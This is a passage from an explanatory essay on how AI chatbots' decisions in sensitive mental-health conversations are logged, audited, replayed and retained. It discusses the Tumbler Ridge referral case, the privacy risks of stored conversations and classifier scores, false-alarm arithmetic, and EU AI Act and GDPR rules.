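On average, the artifacts contained answers to 6.0 of the six questions and the admission log to 2.0. But Chernov built the system and wrote the questions, and most of the questions that the log couldn't be used to answer are about choosing among alternatives, which an admission check never does. The test shows, as expected, that a record of a choice contains more about the choice than a record of a single verdict. It involved no conversations or human auditors.

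In all ten cases Chernov checked, the chosen candidate was the top-ranked one that had passed the rules, according to the record. This check would expose a record whose choice contradicts its own scores. It can't expose a wrong score or a misapplied rule, because it takes the scores and rule results from the record. Chernov therefore goes too far in concluding that an auditor can verify a decision without the rules or the original inputs, since the auditor could verify only the final choice among the scored candidates.

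The prototype also got full marks without recording the circumstances of any decision, because none of the six questions covers them. For a chatbot, those circumstances include what the system believed about the user. An auditor of the invented conversation would need a seventh question about whether the system estimated acute risk at 0.10 or 0.53 when it made its decision.

Brain API allowed anything that no rule forbade. This assumption went unnoticed with the Kubernetes rules but came to light in a second trial, on rules written in a language called Cedar, which forbids anything not explicitly allowed. Chatbot software also needs a default, either sending the reply or holding it back, for when the classifier times out and no rule applies. The record should show which default was in force.

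Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, keeps the language model away from the log. The model can only propose an action. Separate code checks the proposal against fixed rules, accepts or declines it, and writes exactly one log entry for each proposal, naming the rule behind any refusal. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 while the other proposes to spend $60,000. Together the proposals exceed the budget, so code that sees both can refuse one. Sterling proves that the design follows its rules and records every decision. The proof doesn't show that the rules are well chosen, and the code would enforce bad rules just as strictly. The log also covers only actions the model proposed, so if the invented chatbot never proposed asking about safety, the log would not show that option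 being refused.

### When the agent decides to do nothing

Keeping things as they are is also a choice, but it is easy to leave out of a log because nothing happens. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) describes an agent that records this choice every time. The agent runs on Claude Code, which reads a plain-text file of instructions and reviews 30 days of data on sleep, phone use and bedtime habits. It then decides whether to add, change, keep or remove reminders on the user's phone, with a limit of three a day. For each run, it logs the dates and amount of data, any missing data, each reminder it reviewed, its decision and reasons, and any errors.

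The agent ran eight times between 14 and 20 August 2026 on the first author's own data. In the first three runs, it changed nothing and logged that the patterns were unclear or that it had too little data. On 16 August, it found that days with fewer steps repeatedly coincided with shorter sleep, so it added an afternoon walking reminder. In the last four runs, it kept the reminder and logged that too little time had passed to judge it. Because the agent logged an entry for every run, a reader can distinguish a run in which it chose to change nothing from one that failed.

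That is useful in a chat log too. For the invented message, an auditor can learn something from "carry on, expected cost 12.2, not chosen" or from "carry on, chosen", but an empty field could mean either or neither. But the agent wrote its own reasons. An auditor can check in the home-automation software, which delivers the reminders, that the walking reminder exists, but not that the step counts prompted it. Rezaee and Boccagno did not test whether the reminders improved anybody's sleep, and they say that a successful run doesn't make the agent's decisions appropriate.

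### Running the decision again

If the log contains the belief state, the menu and the costs, anyone can repeat the software's choice exactly. The language model's part is harder. To replay a reply, which means running the agent again from its recorded inputs and settings, an auditor needs at least:

- the exact version of the language model, and of any classifier or filter that affected the reply
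- the whole assembled input, including the system prompt, the retrieved notes and the results of any search
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely fragments, and the seed, the number that starts the random draws

The replay must use the stored search results instead of searching again, and it must not repeat actions. If the original decision was to notify a contact, repeating it would send that person an alarming message months late.

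Even with all of this, the words may come out differently. A company may have changed the model without changing its name. Computers also round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Servers usually process many users' messages together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. When two fragments are almost equally likely, even a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and everything after it may change too. This can happen even with the randomness turned off.

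A different wording therefore doesn't prove that the log is false. An auditor can run the model 20 times and count how often it makes the same choice. If it asks about safety in 18 runs, the logged question was typical. If it asks in only one, the user got an unusual reply. The auditor can also feed the recorded reply back into the model one fragment at a time and check each fragment's probability. If several had almost no chance of appearing, that would suggest that some input is missing or wrong, or that somebody changed the reply.

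### Estimating how another policy would have done

Replay can show what the agent might have written instead, but not how the user would have responded. An auditor can estimate the user's response from the log if the software chose at random between options and recorded the probability of its choice. Health researchers already randomise in this way. Rezaee and Boccagno describe trials in which phones repeatedly assign participants to different prompts or to none.

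In a hypothetical case, clinicians consider it equally defensible to ask directly or to give a crisis line at once, so the software chooses between them at random. It gives the crisis line with probability 0.1 when the classifier score is low and 0.5 when the score is high. Users later say whether the reply helped.

| Score | Conversations | Probability of crisis line | Received it | Said it helped | Weight of each |
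|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |
| High | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

How many users would the crisis line have helped if everyone had received it? Of the 60 who did, it helped 32, or 53%. But that figure is too high, because most of the 60 had high scores, and those users found it more helpful. The correction gives each conversation a weight of 1 divided by the recorded probability, so that each low-score user who received the crisis line stands for ten:

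(2 × 10 + 30 × 2) / 200 = 0.40

The estimate for a policy of always giving the crisis line is therefore 40%. To work out the weights, the auditor needs the probability that applied when the agent chose. She can't recover it if the log records only "crisis line" and the company has since changed the probabilities.

The estimate is unreliable where the probability was low. One more satisfied user among the ten with low scores would raise it by five percentage points, compared with one point for one more among the 50 with high scores. The method also can't evaluate an option that the software never chooses. Software that follows the cost table above always picks the option with the lowest cost, so its log contains no evidence about how the crisis line would have worked. Randomising would fill that gap, but no operator should let chance decide whether to ignore somebody who may be suicidal. The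 method is defensible only between options that informed people regard as about equally good, and even there it measures whether users said a reply helped, not whether they were safe.

The recorded probability also has to be that of the option, not its exact wording. If a reply has 60 fragments and the model gave each a probability of 0.8, the whole reply had a probability of about 1.5 in a million, and its weight would be useless. This is another reason to have software choose from a short menu.

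### When people make the choice

The options may include passing the conversation to a person, in which case the decision to audit is that person's. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers then checked whether the account had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

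About a dozen employees reviewed the messages and apparently disagreed, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Some wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard. The company's leadership decided not to inform them. Families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district have since sued. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations played any role.

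A record made in June 2025 could settle much of this if it showed who decided, what each person recommended and which options they had. OpenAI may well have such a record, and the lawsuits may make it public. For now, the public has to choose between allegations, press reports and the company's later statements.

OpenAI has given its grounds in general terms. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also said it avoids referring too many cases because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. These are real harms, like the one scored 40 in the invented table for notifying a contact over a figure of speech. But OpenAI gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how probable an attack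 had to be before the company would accept those harms.

The rule has changed since then. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI now takes into account that a user may pose a risk without discussing a target, means and timing, and that it would refer the same account if it discovered it today. An auditor would therefore call the 2025 decision wrong under the new rule, but might not under the old one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported in March that Canada's AI minister had asked for a similar comparison on a larger scale, in which OpenAI would reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. A company can do that only if it kept the flagged messages, and it can learn from the result only if it also kept the original decisions.

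The record should include what happened after the ban. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and according to O'Leary, OpenAI found it only after her name became public, although the company had a system for detecting people who return after a ban. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that a journalist asked whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account and got no answer. If they did flag it, a person or an automated system made a second decision; otherwise, the fault lies in detection.

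Far more of the conversation is public than of the decision. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the account history contains more than 29,000 messages over 4,000 pages. OpenAI's figures for daily use extend past November 2025, so the reviewers in June couldn't have seen some of those messages. To judge the reviewers fairly, an auditor would need to know which messages they opened.

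British Columbia's privacy commissioner has asked for OpenAI's policies and practices as well as the conversations. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting the order in court. In the American lawsuits, OpenAI asked for the conversations to stay sealed. *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December and ordered most of them into the public record, except for a name and any practical instructions for making weapons.

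## What do people risk when sensitive conversations are kept?

The conversations that Judge Corley ordered into the public record came from a user who killed eight people. Many people confide in chatbots, and most of them are no danger to others. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap.

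NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplies the 0.15% by the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI claims, which gives 1.35 million people a week. This total assumes that the share, which dates from 2025, hadn't changed by August 2026. It also counts everyone whose messages OpenAI's software flagged as suicidal planning, which may include people who were writing fiction or asking about a friend. Surveys suggest that milder disclosures are far more common. NPR cites a survey in which 3 in 10 American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health, and a study that found up to 1 in 5 teenagers and young adults did the same.

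### In court

A Washington Post review of public records and local news found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, because neither the police nor the parties to a civil case have to show a court everything they collect.

One of the 12 cases involved a boy identified in court papers as R.K.C. In 2023 he sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that their apps had caused years of addiction and mental-health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put them into the court record. In one, from when he was 14, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement and being happy. By July 2026 he had settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta, partly because his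 lawyers doubted that he could cope with a long trial. One of those lawyers said the chat logs had no bearing on the outcome, which would mean he lost his privacy over records that did not affect the result. People who sue over harm to their mental health invite questions about it, so those who have confided a lot in a chatbot may have more to lose by going to court.

In other cases, exposure helped solve a crime. Police in Springfield, Missouri, suspected a student named Ryan Schaefer of damaging 17 cars, and he let them search his phone. At about 3:47 on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to five years' probation. A defence lawyer told the Post that most people agree to such searches.

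The Post's companion piece, *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* in the Daily Herald, adds that many of the transcripts came from users' own devices. A phone shows only the transcript, so anyone who wanted the invented user's score of 0.41 would have to get it from the company.

### Requests to the company

Government agencies increasingly request user data from OpenAI. The next table combines OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with the requests received in early 2026, which are listed in its *Trust & transparency*. In content requests, such as search warrants, agencies ask for what users typed and what ChatGPT replied. In non-content requests, they ask for names, email addresses and payment details. The numbers in brackets are the requests after which OpenAI disclosed data.

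| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts, or about one for every eleven million weekly users. The risk to any one person is tiny, but requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. OpenAI publishes its count of American national-security requests only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for the same half-year. Anthropic reported no government requests of any kind for the first half of 2025.

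The counts also don't distinguish between types of request. An ordinary warrant covers the conversations of a known suspect. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that instead required OpenAI to search its records for particular prompts to identify an unknown user. Such a search can also turn up people who happened to type something similar.

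### Staff who read and report

A company can also start an investigation itself. According to an arrest report described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, a woman in Lee County, Florida, told Anthropic's chatbot Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. She allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the conversation, its review team read it, and the company told the police, who arrested her on a felony charge. She said she used Claude as a diary. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* reports that she denied planning an attack and that a court will decide whether she is guilty.

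The Florida statute covers threats made "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person." In this case, the other person may be Anthropic's staff. If nobody at the company had been able to read the conversation, prosecutors might have found it harder to argue that an entry in a chatbot "diary" was a threat.

Darren Zhou's case is a better argument for review. According to a police affidavit reported by Waldvogel and De Vynck, he had told ChatGPT repeatedly since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police identified the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to eight years' probation. OpenAI's report may well have protected her. But the court documents also say that Zhou told the chatbot he planned to harm himself, so the file contains a disclosure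 of his own distress along with the threats.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how typical these cases are. OpenAI declined to tell the Post how often it reports users to the police. Anthropic publishes the number of emergency requests it receives, but Tom's Hardware notes that the figure doesn't include reports the company makes on its own initiative. The public mostly hears about a report when it leads to an arrest. One exception was in August 2026, when Anthropic told police that a Claude user in San Francisco had threatened its chief executive, and the police neither arrested nor charged the user.

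The invented message probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's standard for reporting to the police, which requires a danger to others. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, allows disclosure to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property", and "any person" could include the user. A police visit may save someone who is about to attempt suicide, but it may also discourage someone who was only tired of applying for jobs from confiding in anyone the next time.

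Staff may also read conversations that contain no sign of danger. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* refers to reports that contractors judging the quality of output from the image editor in Microsoft's Copilot could see users' prompts and uploaded photographs. Some of the material was sexual or disturbing.

For teenagers, the reader may be a parent. ChatGPT for Teens can alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, tested it with more than a dozen accounts and found that the alerts often came late or not at all. In the test, only accounts with weeks of sensitive history produced alerts. OpenAI disputes the test, saying that much of it may have finished before the parental controls were active. If Common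 Sense Media is right, the alerts may depend on stored history, so a service that stored less might warn fewer parents. Whether an alert makes a teenager safer also depends on the parent.

### When records leak

Records can also reach strangers without anyone at the company choosing to disclose them. Vastaamo was a private psychotherapy company in Finland. In October 2020, an extortionist with its stolen patient records published some of them and emailed patients, demanding money to keep their notes private. Therapists had written those notes, so patients risked having a therapist's impressions of them published, along with what they had said. In that respect, the records were more like a log of inferred beliefs than a transcript.

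ChatGPT conversations have also leaked, and the National Law Review relays an analysis of 1,000 of them, several of which contained full names, addresses or ID numbers. It does not describe what happened to the people named. The conversations came to more than 43 million words, an average of about 43,000 each, and that much text is hard to anonymise. A data-protection lawyer interviewed in TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* warns that people can remain identifiable after their names are removed. The invented user asked for help with a covering letter earlier that evening, and covering letters usually include a name, an address and a work history.

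### Commercial use

There is much less evidence on commercial use. PR Times' *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of state attorneys general had sent OpenAI a broad subpoena about advertising, user engagement and data handling. A technology blog, OraCore's *OpenAI’s June 2026 push spans agents, payments, and legal heat* (2026), says 42 states are involved and that the subpoena also covers retention and health data. Neither account reports any finding that OpenAI used disclosures of distress to sell things.

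A memory entry such as "user feeling discouraged" is stored to improve later replies, but a company could also use it to help an advertiser choose whom to offer an expensive training course or a loan. The user might never connect the advert with the conversation.

### Why a stored guess can do more harm than the words

Suppose the invented user is later in a custody dispute, and the other parent's lawyer obtains the log. The transcript contains an ambiguous sentence, typed at 1:40 a.m. after an evening of job applications, and the belief state contains "acute risk 0.53". The user could explain the sentence, and a judge could read what came before it. The user would find it much harder to explain a number they had never seen, from a system they don't understand.

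The number may also be wrong, as it was when it was based on the misread note about the user's sister. The transcript of that night doesn't contain the mistake, so the user would need the memory entry and its sources to challenge the number. The original note also revealed that the sister had suicidal thoughts, though she may never have used the chatbot and had no say in what it recorded.

Labels are also easier to search than words. A search for "don't see the point" meant to find people in distress would also return students' complaints about algebra, and would miss everyone who expressed their distress differently. If the company stores distress scores in a database, a single query can list every account that scored above 0.9. An extortionist like the one who targeted Vastaamo's patients could use those scores to sort victims by how desperate they seemed.

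However, deleting the labels and keeping the text gives people only limited protection. Anyone who holds the transcripts can run a classifier over them and create new labels, just as somebody could have scored Adam Raine's messages after his death. Deletion does prevent casual searches, and it stops anyone from presenting the label as what the company believed at the time. A score stored without the text may reveal less than the conversation, because 0.41 on its own contains none of the user's words. It becomes dangerous when a reader can link it to a person and takes it for a diagnosis.

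### How many flags would be wrong

As with the age estimates, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, and the problem is worse here because so few users are at risk. Suppose that 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The classifier's two rates are invented for this example.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
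|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, about 12%, are at risk. A classifier that caught everyone at risk would raise this share to 13%, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of users who are not at risk. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise the share to 57%.

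In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. The post doesn't give the classifier's error rates. If the 0.15% is the share of users whom the software flagged, the false-positive rate must be well below the invented 1%, which would by itself flag far more than 0.15% of users. But even a rate of 0.1% would account for about two-thirds of the flagged users, and the true share at risk would be closer to 0.05%.

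A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts a gentle question, but it can do more if the company stores it, and stored false alarms accumulate. Suppose the classifier rates each user once a week and wrongly flags a random 1% of those not at risk. After a year, 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%, of users not at risk have at least one false flag on record. If the company deletes flags after four weeks, the share at any time is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. The real difference would probably be smaller, since the same people tend to set off false alarms repeatedly, for instance because they write crime novels or joke about death. Still, putting a lasting label on someone's account should require a higher threshold than asking whether they are all right.

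If one of the 150 people the classifier missed dies, the company could cite that person's low score as evidence that there were no warning signs.

### Whether people would say less if they knew

Logging could also make a chatbot less useful to people in distress, if they hold back because they expect someone to read what they write. The evidence on this is mostly indirect. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles about chatbots in the role of therapist. Privacy and confidentiality came up in 62 of them, more than any other theme, but only 11 articles used empirical methods such as surveys or interviews. The review also mentions a small study in which people were readier to open up when they thought they were talking to a computer. That study concerned whether people thought a human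 was listening, and provides little evidence about the effect of expecting a record. But if some of their candour came from believing that no human would judge them, learning that staff may read the conversation could plausibly reduce it.

Many users don't seem to expect this. In a DuckDuckGo survey reported by TechRadar, as many as 75% of respondents didn't know that law enforcement could subpoena their chatbot conversations. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and benefits from such a finding, but the court cases suggest much the same. A cybersecurity expert told ABC 17 News that suspects often ask chatbots very direct questions because they assume their conversations are confidential. R.K.C.'s lawyer said that a 15-year-old might type things he wouldn't tell a therapist, without realising that they could appear in a report by the other side's expert.

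Privacy policies do little to correct this. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025) tested five chatbots popular with young people by posing as a schoolgirl with social anxiety and a student with depression, then rated each chatbot on 41 points. Even as adults with research training, they found the privacy policies difficult to understand. They held the conversations in 2024, so some of the chatbots may have changed. Sobowale and colleagues also note that many young people use chatbots secretly, partly because they fear being judged, so they may have nobody to ask what a policy means.

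Researchers could test this directly by showing a plain notice to a random half of the people who start a conversation, then comparing how many in each group mention distress that they had reported on a separate questionnaire. They should test several versions of the notice, because "we keep this for 30 days", "our staff may read this" and "we may tell the police" could have quite different effects. If disclosure fell, companies would have to choose between warning people clearly, which would leave some without help, and letting people continue to confide under a false impression. Companies could make that choice easier by keeping conversations for less time and sharing them with fewer people.

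### What deletion takes away

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and looking for work when she died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents had thought her anxiety and poor sleep came from uncertainty about her future. Their guess was much the same as the one in the invented reasoning text, "probably worn out by job hunting". According to NPR, neither they nor her best friend knew how bad things were, and her therapist didn't know that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry on Rottenberg's laptop.

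If those conversations had disappeared after a month, her family might never have known about them. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat already works roughly this way. According to Digital Trends, it keeps conversations out of the user's history and deletes them within 30 days, unless OpenAI has safety or legal reasons to keep them longer. People with something painful to say have good reason to choose it, but if they come to harm, their families may find no record of the conversations on their laptops.

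Rottenberg's mother has since shared the whole conversation with NPR, and the public has learned something from it about what people tell chatbots. But Rottenberg had kept it from the people closest to her, and nobody can now ask her whether she wanted them to read it. Keeping the record helps her family understand but takes away some of her privacy, and both are serious concerns.

Lost records also weaken lawsuits. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 13 suits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. With the model gone, the plaintiffs depend on the records. OpenAI needs them too, and could count the times ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help only because his chat history survived. Users who were harmed and lived also need the evidence, but they may have deleted the conversation themselves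 while in distress.

People can also delete records to hide something. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Michigan tyre salesman, sued by his former employer, who asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted. He hadn't deleted the chat, and the employer learned about the missing email when it found his question during a search of his devices. The employer accused him of tampering with evidence, and the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees because she found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information.

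A chat company that deletes its logs early also deletes evidence that could be used against it, and it can say, perhaps sincerely, that it is protecting users' privacy. Families and friends can copy a transcript from a laptop, as the Raines and Rottenberg's friend could, but only the company holds the classifier scores and rejected drafts. The Raines sued about four months after their son died. Under a 30-day limit with no exceptions, by then OpenAI would have deleted any internal record of whether its software detected that he was in danger.

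## What does the law require to be kept, and what to be deleted?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of some AI systems for at least six months, which would have been long enough for the Raines, who sued four months after their son died. But nobody has to comply with this rule before December 2027, and even then it probably won't cover most chatbots. European data-protection law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Until somebody sues, American law mostly lets a company choose how long to keep conversations.

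### The AI Act's duty to log

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice dangers or substantial changes, track the system once it is on the market, and monitor it in use. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, the article lists what the logs must contain, including who checked each match.

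The law has no such list for chatbots. A log needs to include the classifier score only if the score serves one of the three purposes. A crisis chatbot's scores surely do, since without them nobody could tell that the classifier was missing emergencies. The case for logging rejected drafts is weaker, and a provider could argue either way.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a baseline for planning retention. If a hospital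 rents a chatbot, the provider may hold the scores while the hospital holds the record of who answered the patient, so an auditor would need both logs.

A log can meet these duties and still not show what went wrong in a conversation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual entries, such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, don't capture breakdowns between people and systems, including unclear roles and failed attempts to repair a misunderstanding. If the invented user replied "no, I just hate covering letters" and the chatbot kept talking about crisis lines, every technical entry could look normal.

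### Which chatbots are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, give examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| System | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that sorts contacts with an emergency mental-health service by urgency | Yes | It performs emergency triage |
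| Companion chatbot that works through text | Not specifically | The Act doesn't list this use |
| Companion that infers emotions from the user's voice or face | Yes | It infers emotions from biometric data |
| Tool that estimates age from a face or typing pattern | No | Age is not a sensitive attribute in this context |
| General-purpose chatbot | It depends | The provider's description of its purpose matters |

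Biometric data means measurements of a person's body or behaviour. The invented chatbot infers low mood from the user's words, which is not emotion recognition under the Act. But the draft treats typing patterns as biometric data, so the logging duties could apply if the software inferred sadness from the user's typing rhythm in the same 1:40 a.m. message.

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest to classify. If a company presents one as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Read literally, this could cover the largest chatbots, because people turn to them in a crisis. But the triage example concerns people who contact an emergency service. A chatbot that gives out the number of a crisis line doesn't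 rank callers for that service, so the invented chatbot probably stays outside this category.

Under the draft, a chatbot whose purpose is on the list keeps its classification even if a company adds a human reviewer. If the company splits the system into parts that jointly influence an individual decision, the European Commission would assess them as a single system, so the company couldn't exempt one of them. A triage service would therefore have trouble leaving its risk classifier out of the log by calling it a separate product.

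### The new dates and the unfinished standards

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published nine days before that date, postponed them. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws, including some medical devices.

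A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear from the amended article whether a new model counts as a significant change. If it does, few chat systems would stay exempt for long, because companies replace their models often. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order a company it supervises under the Act to retain any data needed to check compliance. This power may matter more to chatbot companies. A company that disobeys risks a fine. The Office has five years from an infringement to act, but an order in the fifth year can't recover a log that the company lawfully deleted after six months.

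Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents, including deaths. This duty applies to the model behind a chatbot even if the chatbot is not high-risk. It requires a file on each known incident, not a log of every conversation, so it helps only if somebody has connected a death with the chatbot.

Two technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. It covers how to identify the events to log and how often to reconsider them. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the standard is intended for harmonisation under the Act, which would let a company that follows it presume that it meets the matching legal requirements.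 In the draft's contents list, storage, retention, log protection and privacy share a single page, while remote biometric identification gets about three, so the standard is unlikely to specify how long to keep distress scores.

The European draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, but that neither it nor the European standard was finished.

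### What the GDPR limits

The General Data Protection Regulation has applied across the EU since May 2018, and it covers every chatbot that handles personal data there, high-risk or not. Article 5 requires a company to collect only the data it needs for specified purposes, and to keep that data in identifiable form no longer than necessary for those purposes. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so a company has to choose a period for each purpose and be able to defend it. For example, a company could keep logs for six months to investigate complaints about crisis replies, but the chance that an auditor might find them useful one day is too vague to count as a purpose.

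An agent's inferred beliefs about a user also count as personal data. In the Nowak case (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments of a person are information about that person. A note reading "user feeling discouraged" is clearly such an assessment.

Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their data, normally within a month, along with its source and the planned retention period. The invented user could therefore request the score of 0.41 and the note about looking for work. In the Pankki S case (C-579/21, 2023), a bank customer asked which employees had looked at his file. The Court held that he could learn when and why they had done so, but usually not their names. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user could find out that a reviewer had opened a conversation.

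Article 16 lets people correct data about them, such as the misread note about the sister. Article 17 lets them have data erased, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company can still keep the data where European or national law requires it, or where somebody needs it for a legal claim. Article 18 also lets a person make a company keep data it would otherwise delete, if that person needs it for a legal claim. Somebody harmed by a chatbot's reply could use this right if they ask before the company deletes the log. The GDPR gives no such rights over a dead person's data, so the parents of a European teenager in Adam Raine's position would have to rely on national law or a lawsuit.

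### When a guess becomes health data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special-category data, including health data, unless an exception applies. Since the Court of Justice's August 2022 decision in Case C-184/20, a company would struggle to argue that its log contains no health data because the entries are only guesses made by software.

The case came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of their spouses or partners. Readers can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The Court held that publishing data from which people could deduce a sensitive trait counts as processing special-category data.

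An entry reading "probable acute risk" is an easier case because it directly records a conclusion about somebody's mental health. The ruling matters more for the entries around it. "Crisis panel shown, 1:41 a.m." contains no medical term, but anyone could work out what it implies. The same is true of an entry showing that the conversation went to a suicide-prevention reviewer. So a company can't avoid Article 9 by deleting the score and keeping the record of the action that the score triggered.

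Calling an inference "probable" doesn't remove the protection either. In the Lindenapotheke case (C-21/23, 2024), about medicines ordered online, the Court found that the orders were health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. In a case against Meta (C-252/21, 2023), it had held that the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct, so a user wrongly flagged as being in danger has the same protection as one flagged correctly.

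None of the exceptions in Article 9 fits a general-purpose chatbot well. Explicit consent is the most likely to apply, but the company would have to obtain it in advance, because the classifier rates each message before anyone could ask the user about it. The exception for protecting somebody's life applies only if the user is physically or legally unable to consent, and users who can type are usually able to. A health service can rely on the exception for care if professionals bound by secrecy are responsible for processing the data.

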